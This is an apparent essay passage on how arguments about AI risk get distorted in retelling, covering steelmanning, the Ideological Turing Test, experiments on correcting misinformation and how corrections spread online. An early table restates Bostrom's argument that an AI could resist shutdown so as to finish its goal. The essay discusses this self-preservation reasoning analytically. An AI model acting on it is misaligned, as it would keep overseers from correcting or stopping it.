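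In the *Ideological Turing Test*, a person tries to state an opposing view so well that its holders think the person shares it. Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011) after the economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan added that a fair contest has to compare people in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a political philosopher's views would prove little.

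The law professor Ilya Somin soon tried imitating liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he blamed this partly on his readers already knowing he was a libertarian. Bensinger wants a looser version of the test, in which people must describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly but don't have to imitate their jargon. That version is more useful for correcting drift, because someone can sound convincing by copying a group's slang and still get its argument wrong.

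### One argument in four versions

Bostrom's argument that an AI would have reasons to avoid being shut down shows how these norms differ.

| Version | The argument |
|---|---|
| Straw man | AI will be afraid of dying, so it will kill anyone who reaches for the off switch. |
| Bostrom's argument, condensed | For many final goals that concern the future, an agent can do more to achieve its goal if it still exists. This gives it a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival. |
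| Steelman | Developers train AI on human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. The AI may learn to want the same thing and resist being switched off. |
| Attempt at the Ideological Turing Test | Pick almost any job that isn't finished yet. An AI doing that job needn't fear death. It only has to notice that the job probably won't get done if someone switches it off. If a copy would do the work just as well, it may not mind being switched off at all. |

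The steelman is a different argument from Bostrom's. In the steelman, the AI values its own survival because people do, whereas Bostrom's point is that it needn't value survival at all. A reader might still sincerely think the steelman is an improvement, because it applies to the kind of AI that companies now build, it doesn't assume that an AI has a stable final goal, and researchers could test it by changing the training text.

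The two arguments are therefore open to different objections. Removing every story about survival from the training text might solve the problem in the steelman, but it wouldn't help with an AI that had worked out for itself that it can't finish a job while switched off. If training doesn't produce AI systems with stable goals, that undermines Bostrom's argument but not the steelman.

The last version follows Bostrom's reasoning without copying his sentences. It also covers a case that the condensed statement leaves out, in which an AI can hand its work to a copy of itself. The addition is faithful because Bostrom says elsewhere in his paper that a software agent needn't care about preserving one particular copy of itself. Getting such a case right is better evidence of understanding than rewording the original. Still, only people who accept Bostrom's argument could say whether this version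 passes the ideological Turing test.

### The case for steelmanning

Someone can refute every argument their opponents make and still be wrong, because there may be a better argument for their opponents' conclusion. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who later led AISafety.info's editors, advised anyone interested in truth to "fix your opponents' arguments for them".

People who find the first argument they hear for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so the people who know the arguments best are mostly those who were inclined to accept them. A sceptic's objection may look naive only because the sceptic hasn't read the standard replies. A commenter under Bensinger's post suggested that readers who are worried about AI should repair such objections before dismissing them, but also wondered whether it would be better to pay some sceptics to study the arguments properly.

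Yudkowsky dislikes steelmanning, but he thinks people should do it to avoid dismissing the whole idea of AGI after reading a bad argument for it in the media. Someone who knew the TIME article's proposal only from Vice's headline would do better to imagine a smarter version than to laugh at it, though reading the article would be better still.

### How a steelman becomes a drifted version

Bensinger collected objections from people whose arguments had been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication", and that the supposed improvement is usually weaker than the real argument. One would expect this when the reader knows less about the subject than the author, because the reader replaces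 the step that looks wrong, which may be the step that took the author longest to work out.

Bensinger's own objection is that what a person believes is a question of fact, and a reader who assumes the most respectable similar belief will often get it wrong. In an example that forum users have discussed, an ancient Roman reads a progressive's article arguing for more generous welfare and finds the argument stupid. He then steelmans it by deciding that more welfare would win the favour of Annona, the goddess of the grain supply. He now takes the proposal more seriously, but he has learned nothing about why the progressive supports it.

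The Roman does little harm if he keeps the new argument to himself or presents it as his own, but he misleads people if he credits it to the progressive. The same mistake can happen with AI risk arguments, even when everyone is trying to be fair. A blogger might write that "the best version of Bostrom's argument" is that AI learns to value survival from human writing. Someone then quotes the blogger but drops the words "the best version of". A critic reads Bostrom's 2012 paper, finds a different argument, and accuses Bostrom's defenders of having changed it.

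A flattering version of an argument is probably harder to correct than a hostile one, because authors are less likely to notice or complain when someone makes them look sensible. Shapira's account softened the airstrike proposal in this way, and it took an opponent to object.

An improved argument can also be unfair to earlier critics. Aikin and Casey call this an *iron man* and illustrate it with a 2012 television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan, which is easier to support but isn't what Cantor had said, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Similarly, if a defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* softened its thesis to "superintelligence carries a serious risk of disaster", reviewers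 who had attacked the near-certainty in the book would seem to have attacked a straw man, although they had read the book correctly.

### The defenders' reply

*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) argues that Bensinger has his priorities backwards. Its writer usually wants to know what the world is like and cares much less about what other people believe about it. The writer couldn't pass the test as a believer in extrasensory perception and sees no need to learn how. The writer also argues that critics shouldn't have to pass a test before they speak, since this would make it harder for them to point out mistakes. Programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes and nobody feels misrepresented, so the writer sees no reason to treat arguments differently.

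The writer concedes that some people make an argument worse while believing they are improving it, and recommends that they use the Ideological Turing Test. The test also helps when someone keeps attacking a straw man, since asking them to restate your view in their own words may bring the conversation back to what you actually argued.

Another defender described an hour-long argument about whether people can have free will in a world governed by physical laws. His religious opponent eventually said she believed that people have free will even though God knows the future, so she largely agreed with him and had objected mainly to how he put it. If either of them had translated the other's view into familiar terms earlier, they could have spent the hour on what they disagreed about.

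The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they want to answer different questions. Steelmanning helps a person decide whether AI is dangerous, since that depends on the best argument, whoever made it. Anyone describing what Bostrom or Narayanan thinks needs the Ideological Turing Test, or at least Rapoport's first rule. Yudkowsky suggests wording that separates the two tasks, in which the reader rejects someone's reason for a conclusion but accepts the conclusion because of another argument. The reader then has to accept that the original reason may matter later on. Writing "Bostrom argues this, and I think a better argument would be that" adds only one clause and prevents most of the harm from steelmanning.

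The test also needs a group of people who share a view. Turner and Yudkowsky both worry about AI, but many researchers might accept a statement of "the alignment problem" that relied on inner and outer misalignment, while Turner might reject it. If the original argument is ambiguous, two readers could each pass the test with different judges and still disagree about what the argument means.

### Whether people can state opposing views

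None of the experiments described here concerns AI. The closest thing is a set of structured debates between forecasters who disagree about AI risk.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people in equal numbers from both sides of three British disputes, over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

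These figures are less encouraging than they look because the pass mark was sometimes very low. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, so a vegan's imitation could pass if non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Under a stricter rule that required agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also removed insults before anyone rated the reasons. One vaccine supporter had written of "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and raters saw the same claim in the first person without the insult. Many people who can list an opponent's reasons in a study may not describe them that politely elsewhere.

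People who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass the test. Those who passed thought better of their opponents, but the difference was usually small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. Brand and colleagues can't tell whether understanding opponents makes people respect them or the other way round.

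Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which American partisans did even better. 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. Half of them, chosen at random, had to pretend they belonged to the party they opposed. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements and tried to spot the fakes. These readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own side. Strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates.

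A commenter objected that this isn't much of a test, since anyone can write a paragraph and, unlike in Caplan's chat room, the readers couldn't ask questions. That seems right, because a statistical model could correctly classify about 70% of the statements, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Most Americans also hear the two parties' positions constantly, but few people have heard Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to protect its goal.

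An earlier experiment had a different result. For *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the American health-care law, and compared their answers with real arguments. According to Experimental History, the partisans did poorly. The results may differ because of the subject or because of what each study measured. Opponents can agree with a reason that they don't often give, so the same person could pass Brand and colleagues' test and fail Yeomans's.

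Surveys also suggest that partisans misjudge each other. Experimental History mentions findings that Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think sexism exists, while Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders. But some people may give insulting answers just to show dislike, and researchers may choose questions they expect people to get badly wrong. Knowing why opponents hold a view is also different from knowing how many of them hold it.

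### Whether practice helps

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked 203 students to argue for their own side or the opposing one on divisive issues such as abortion law. Some only wrote a case, while others also debated a fellow student in an anonymous chat. Students won only if judges later decided that they had argued better and were not pretending to hold their view.

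Students who wrote the other side's case immediately felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect had faded by the follow-up two to six weeks later. Among students who debated from the other side, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations remained at the follow-up. The comparison between writing and debating is weak because the researchers didn't assign students to them at random. They ran 13 debate sessions first and then six writing sessions, with only 52 students in the writing group.

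Writing the opposing case also shifted the students' opinions towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations at first, and part of the shift lasted. Someone who wants less polarisation may welcome this, but it isn't evidence of better understanding, since people can talk themselves into a bad argument as well as a good one. How well students did with the judges made no difference to how much they changed. Gamba and colleagues measured feelings and opinions, but not whether the students described the other side more accurately afterwards, which is what would matter for drift.

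### Who follows the norm

People who can restate a view accurately don't always do so. Bensinger recommended the Ideological Turing Test in 2022 but later misdescribed MacAskill's views, and readers of Barnett misdescribed his views while trying to be accurate. Both mistakes were discovered only because the summaries were public and MacAskill and Barnett could respond. Bensinger would probably have caught his mistake sooner if he had sent MacAskill a draft.

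Only about 30–40% of Gamba and colleagues' students said they would repeat the exercise without pay. A journalist on a deadline has even less time for it, and someone who wants to make an opponent look foolish has no reason to try. So mostly people who already care about fair argument follow the norm. Many of them read the forums where its supporters discuss it, and they are also the most likely to have seen the author's own clarification.

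How much good an adopter does depends on their place in the chain of retellings. Even if the newsletter writer in the opening example had described the paper perfectly, the podcast host could still have dropped the word "could". If the host had checked the paper and sent the researcher a two-sentence summary, every listener would have heard the right claim, even if the newsletter had got it wrong. A host with 100,000 listeners who does this before recording protects more people than a thousand forum users who do it with each other.

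## Experiments on whether corrections change beliefs

People who already believe a distorted version of an argument need somebody to correct them, and psychologists and political scientists have tested how well corrections work. The researchers show the correction directly to their subjects, so the results measure only its effect and how well subjects remember it, not how many people it would otherwise reach.

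### The warehouse fire

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual procedure. Subjects read 10 to 15 short statements, one at a time, about an unfolding event. In a well-known version by the psychologists Johnson and Seifert, the event is a warehouse fire, and an early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it. A later statement retracts this. Subjects then answer open questions. Some test memory, and others require inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

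*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes two other groups used for comparison. One reads about the liquids but never sees the retraction, and the other never reads about the liquids. Subjects who saw the retraction typically rely on the liquids less than the first group but more than the second. The gap between them and the second group is the *continued influence effect*, the tendency of corrected information to keep shaping people's reasoning.

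Forgetting the correction doesn't fully explain why people keep relying on withdrawn claims. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment with a fictitious report of a liquor-store robbery, which first said that police suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew this. When the researchers asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some subjects answered that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language, which the report had never mentioned. Yet most subjects recalled the correction when the researchers asked about it directly.

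### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, often report effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If a correction does nothing, *d* is 0, and half the people who see it believe the false claim less than the average person who didn't see it. If *d* is 0.4, about 66% do, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

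*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) and *Fact-Checking* (2020) both measure how far corrections change people's beliefs. The first combines 65 studies on subjects ranging from health to marketing, and the second covers politics. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) uses 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much of the misinformation's influence remains after a correction. Chan and Albarracín estimated both the change in belief and the remaining influence in a 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation, and later revised their figures.

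| Meta-analysis | Subject | Change due to the correction (d) | Influence left afterwards (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and Murphy | Various | 0.75 (converted from r = .35) | – |
| *Fact-Checking* | Politics | 0.29 | – |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Various | – | 0.10 (converted from r = –.05) |
| Chan and Albarracín | Science | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Walter and Tukachinsky's result is only just statistically distinguishable from zero, so the corrections they studied removed most of the misinformation's influence. But Walter and Murphy found that corrections worked much better on claims researchers had invented for a study (a d of about 1.1) than on real-world claims (about 0.3), a difference that doesn't show in their average. That makes sense, because people have no stake in invented claims. Drifted arguments about AI circulate in the real world, and many of the people who repeat them have taken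 sides, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

Chan and Albarracín's abstract sounds gloomier than their row of the table. They wrote that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". They based this on a combined figure, which after the revision was d = 0.11 (95% range –0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure pools two different kinds of effect.

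The meta-analysis scored the drop in belief after a correction as positive and the belief that remained as negative, so a correction that removed exactly half of a false belief would average out to zero. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to scoring the diet of someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. You could score the diet +5 for the weight lost or –5 for the weight still to lose, but averaging the two would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

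In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) say they never suggested that corrections do nothing. Zero on their scale means that the effect of the correction and the persistence of the misinformation are equally strong. They combined the two partly to offset publication bias, since both ineffective corrections and misinformation that fades easily seem to go unreported. The combined score may help with their main aim, comparing kinds of correction, but judging whether corrections work requires the separate figures. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the combined score.

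The separate figures suggest that corrections removed very roughly half of the false belief, since 0.39 is a little over half of 0.39 + 0.34. This estimate is loose because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. Simmons also warns readers not to cite any of these averages, because the studies differ so much.

The formula for a correction's overall success uses the share of people who give up the false belief, which none of these numbers measures. A d of 0.39 could come from a few people changing their minds completely or from many becoming slightly less sure.

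### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For several years, many people who followed this research feared that corrections could make matters worse, largely because of a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler. *When Corrections Fail* reported a "backfire effect" in which people believed a false claim more strongly after reading a correction. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome information and may end up with more reasons for their old view than they had before.

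In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some versions included a correction reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the United States invaded. The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived. Among conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

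There were only 33 conservatives, so a handful of students' answers account for the difference. The wording may also have contributed. The statement offered an explanation of why nobody had found any weapons, so a conservative could accept most of the correction and still agree with the statement.

The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students. They used a simpler statement about Iraqi weapons, and the correction worked on conservatives. It failed only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a group that included eight people to the right of centre. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among 60 conservatives, whose agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67%. Nyhan and Reifler also corrected a mistake they expected liberals to make, that Bush had banned stem cell research. The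 correction persuaded centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 subjects and 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where one would expect backfire. In an early version covering 36 issues, which they discussed in an interview with Poynter (2016), only the item on Iraqi weapons had backfired. In the final version, they concluded that none of their corrections reliably triggered the effect. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections worked on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

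The larger study deserves more weight. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce the effect, and the positive results have come from subgroups, which differed from study to study. Wood and Porter told Poynter that people were happy to move "at least some of the way", but didn't show that corrections bring people all the way to the truth.

A correction might also backfire by making a false claim more familiar, since refuting a claim usually means repeating it and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. The risk should be greatest for people who first hear the claim from the correction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports three experiments on unfamiliar claims with 1,718 people and finds substantial evidence against this effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to replicate an earlier experiment in which a leaflet of myths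 and facts had seemed to backfire.

Authors can therefore quote a distorted version of their argument to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists a series of misreadings, and these experiments give little reason to think it led many readers to adopt one they would otherwise have avoided.

### What makes a correction work better

A correction works better if it offers another explanation in place of the false one. Someone who learns that flammable liquids didn't cause the fire still has to explain the explosions, and may go back to the liquids because they have no other explanation. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a test with about 200 people. Some corrections referred directly to the false information and others only vaguely, and half of each kind supplied an alternative explanation. The table shows how much less, on average, people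 relied on the misinformation in their answers than people who saw no correction.

| | No alternative | Alternative supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| Vague correction | No drop | 2.51 |

A vague correction with no alternative did not work, but making it specific or adding an alternative made a large difference. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar results from a newer meta-analysis of conspiracy beliefs. Direct fact-checks and alternative explanations reduced belief the most, though only modestly.

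Barnett directly warned that he was *not* saying MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values, but he supplied no alternative. The AI 2027 authors did better by publishing the medians they had actually held. The experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* found no added benefit from telling people where the misinformation came from. An author with space for one extra sentence should use it to state the claim rather than explain how a journalist got it wrong.

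Who makes a correction has some effect on how well it works. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which suggests that a newspaper's own correction would work better than a complaint from the person it misquoted. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people also believe a correction more if they see its source as expert and honest. But *Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of claims attributed to Donald Trump, found that the corrector's identity mattered less than expected, and less than whether subjects supported Trump. Authors are the leading experts on what they meant, but they also have an interest in looking right, and it's hard to know which will matter more to readers.

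Walter and Tukachinsky also found corrections less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. At least two of these conditions applied to the story that the AI 2027 authors had moved their date by seven years, because several well-known newspapers had published it.

*Fact-Checking* also reports that fact-checks have less effect when they refute only part of a claim, which matters for correcting drifted arguments. A correction of the claim that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centres can refute only part of it, because he did propose bombing them, but only to enforce an international ban.

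The layout of a correction matters much less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared ways of arranging myths and facts in four experiments and found that giving any correction mattered far more than its format. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the fact, then the myth, then the fact again. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people in total. The sandwich and an ordinary myth-then-fact layout both worked well, and the sandwich had no advantage. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You’re definitely wrong, maybe*, compared polite, hedged corrections on social media with blunt ones and found that tone also made little difference.

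Warning people beforehand works less well than correcting them afterwards. Walter and Murphy report an average correlation of .16 for forewarnings and .38 for rebuttals. The continued influence effect also persists when researchers warn subjects about it before they read the story. Inoculation, a more ambitious kind of warning, teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that short inoculation videos had some unwanted effects, typically small, such as making viewers worse at recognising that harmless content wasn't manipulative. A general warning that the press distorts arguments about AI might likewise lead people to distrust accurate reports.

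### How long corrections last

Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, write that people update their beliefs extremely well at first but rarely sustain the change. Those who forget the correction are more likely to return to the false belief. So a correction can fail later either because people forget it or because they remember it but still reason from the false detail, as in the robbery experiment.

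*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the delay after a correction and found that simple "accuracy reminders" made the correction's effects last significantly longer. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months and could easily include a reminder of what its members originally predicted in each update.

How quickly a correction's effect fades depends on how memorable the correction was and whether people keep encountering the false claim. One of the more durable effects comes from conversations with an AI model.

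### Conversations with an AI model

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they thought supported it. An AI model briefly summarized the belief, and the person rated how strongly they held it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that person's evidence in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

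The 20% is the average fall in how strongly people believed the theory, not the share who stopped believing it. Someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale and changed by the average amount would end at 64, and would still lean towards the theory. Even so, the result is impressive, because many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change such beliefs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. A chatbot can ask each person which evidence convinced them, while someone writing a leaflet has to guess.

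The AI model persuaded people with claims that were almost all true. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later applied the method to theories that are centuries old and tied to prejudice, and belief in those also fell.

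*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up from November, examines a weakness in the 2024 measurements. The summary that people rated often included the evidence they had given, so a lower rating might mean only that someone had conceded one piece of evidence but still believed in the conspiracy as firmly as before. The follow-up varies how specific the summary is and when people rate it.

It also separates several possible causes that the original conversations combined. Some subjects know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds, and the researchers tell others that the conversation is a debate. Another group receives a single message tailored to their belief instead of a conversation. This single message is the closest of these to an FAQ answer or an author's note, though an author can't tailor a note to each reader.

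This method could be used in a chatbot that asks people what they think Bostrom or Narayanan claims and then answers them from the texts. AISafety.info's chatbot could do something similar. But journalists and historians have investigated many conspiracy theories at length, so GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on them doesn't establish how accurate a model would be about the meaning of a forum post from 2007. A model could easily repeat a distorted version of an argument when retellings greatly outnumber the original. More recent models are much more capable, and one that opens the source and quotes it would be less likely to make this mistake than one that relies on its training.

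### Correcting beliefs about what someone claimed

The researchers wrote the story in the warehouse experiment, so they know the correct answer. A distorted argument gives people a false belief about what somebody claimed, and the evidence for the correct answer is a text that readers may interpret differently.

Some distortions of AI risk arguments can be corrected with facts that anyone can check. For example, Kokotajlo's median forecast in April 2025 was 2028, and Yudkowsky wrote "by airstrike". The tax revenues in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment were similarly easy to check, so the research is a fair guide to how people would respond to such corrections.

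These experiments are a poor guide when the original argument is ambiguous, because they measure success by how persuasive a correction is. If nobody can establish what the paperclip example originally meant, a very persuasive note could replace one unsupported belief with another and still count as a success.

Another difference is that people rarely learn about an argument without also forming an opinion of it. Someone who read that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons probably also concluded that he was reckless. They may later accept that he proposed no such thing and still dismiss his next article because they think he is reckless. The robbery experiment suggests that this could happen even to people who remember the correction. But an unchanged opinion doesn't prove that the false version still influences someone, because a reader can understand the real proposal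 and think it reckless too.

The dispute over science misinformation includes a disagreement about how other papers interpreted Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited it and judged that 18 (35%) took it to show that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín examined the same papers and counted only six (12%).

Part of the gap comes from terminology. In the meta-analysis, the "correction effect" is the drop in belief, and the "debunking effect" is the combined figure that came out near zero. One of the 52 papers cites the meta-analysis to support the view that debunking is ineffective. Chan and Albarracín agree that this paper uses their work to claim that corrections don't work, but they reject Butler and colleagues' charge against it because its author was referring to the debunking effect. Few people who read only the abstract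 would know the difference, since "debunking" and "correcting" mean much the same thing in ordinary English.

Albarracín seems to have blurred the distinction herself. In a 2025 paper, she and a co-author wrote that the meta-analysis found an effect of the correction "which did not achieve statistical significance", although the correction effect was significant. If one of the people who defined the terms can make this mistake, the wording makes it an easy one, and other researchers who made it were hardly careless. Chan and Albarracín fairly clarified their methods when they denied ever calling corrections useless, but that doesn't make their abstract any clearer.

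The two counts measure how often researchers repeated a reading of the meta-analysis, not whether a correction changed anyone's mind. The warehouse procedure could test that directly. One group would read Vice's paraphrase of Yudkowsky's TIME article, another would read the paraphrase followed by his clarification, and a third would read only the original passage. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone what Yudkowsky had proposed and then, separately, what they thought of the proposal.

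## How far corrections travel compared with what they correct

In experiments on false beliefs, researchers make sure that people see the correction. Nobody does this outside the laboratory, and a popular adage known as Brandolini's law gives authors little reason for hope. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the remark became especially popular after someone tweeted a picture of his presentation at a conference in May 2014.

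Read literally, Brandolini's law is only about how much more effort it takes to refute a false claim than to make one. People also quote it to mean that refutations never catch up with errors, which is a separate and much older claim about spread. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". Either claim could be true without the other, because a correction written in one minute can go unread, while a broadcaster can spend a week on one that millions watch.

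Nobody seems to have systematically measured how much more effort it takes to correct a false claim than to make one. The usual evidence is anecdotal. Jeff Yates, a Canadian journalist, spent three days checking a Covid-19 video that he estimated had taken 15 minutes to make. At eight hours a day, that is a ratio of nearly 100 to 1, well above Brandolini's ten. But people tell such stories because the cases were unusually bad, and one fact-check can answer everyone who repeats the claim. The ratio also depends on the error. Anyone can correct "Yudkowsky wants to nuke data centres" by quoting the words "by airstrike", whereas AI 2027 needed a table of medians and an explanation of how a mode differs from a median to correct a misreading. Researchers have studied spread much more thoroughly than effort.

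### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral compared true and false stories tweeted between 2006 and 2017. They took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations and searched Twitter for replies linking to those organisations' websites. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and found everyone who had retweeted that tweet. The data contained about 126,000 *cascades*, each made up of a tweet and its retweets.

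The false stories spread further and faster. True ones rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the original tweeter's followers, activity and account age. Removing automated accounts didn't change the main results. The researchers suspect that novelty helps, because the false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew replies that expressed more surprise.

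Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with true stories, not with corrections, so their numbers don't prove that corrections can't catch up, although they are often cited as proof. Corrections would probably do worse than the true stories did, because a correction usually tells people that something they found interesting didn't happen, while a true story can itself be surprising news. The way the researchers collected their data suggests this too. They found the cascades through replies that linked to fact-checks, so somebody had at some point posted a fact-check under the false tweets, and many of those tweets spread widely anyway.

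Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, which could have skewed the sample. To test this, the researchers had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. A stronger objection is that the size of a cascade isn't the total reach of a story, because a story that thousands of people post independently can reach a huge audience without any single tweet going far. A larger share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found more shares per rumour for true ones, though Vosoughi and colleagues point out that it was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013.

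### What changes when the cascades are the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues wrote that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth. Depth is the length of the longest chain of retweets, and breadth is the largest number of people at any one depth. These findings overlap, because a cascade that reaches more people will nearly always be deeper or broader too. To account for this, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) used the same data to compare true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

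The main result still holds, since false cascades are still larger. But there is no longer any reason to think that falsehoods spread through the network in a distinctive pattern. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* explains that flagging long chains of sharing or demoting accounts with many followers would slow true stories as much as false ones. Ugander suggests making false stories less "infectious" instead, for example by encouraging people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it.

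In a simple model, each person who shares a story leads R other people to share it, on average. If R is below 1, a story started by one person ends up with an average of 1 / (1 − R) sharers. An error with an R of 0.9 gets 10 sharers, while a correction that is half as infectious, with an R of 0.45, gets about 1.8. These numbers are invented, but in any spreading process of this kind, a correction that is somewhat less infectious than the error can end up with a far smaller audience. An author therefore gains a lot by making a correction slightly more worth repeating.

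Both papers share a technical weakness. Twitter credited every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed the story to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. This casts more doubt on claims about a cascade's depth and shape than on claims about its size.

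### Community Notes

The best evidence about actual corrections comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the original post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note that matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its control afterwards.

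Once a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have, but only 13.5% fewer views. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because most of the activity came before the note. These figures imply that about 75% of the reposts and 59% of the views had already happened by then.

The delay made a great difference:

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts |
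|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

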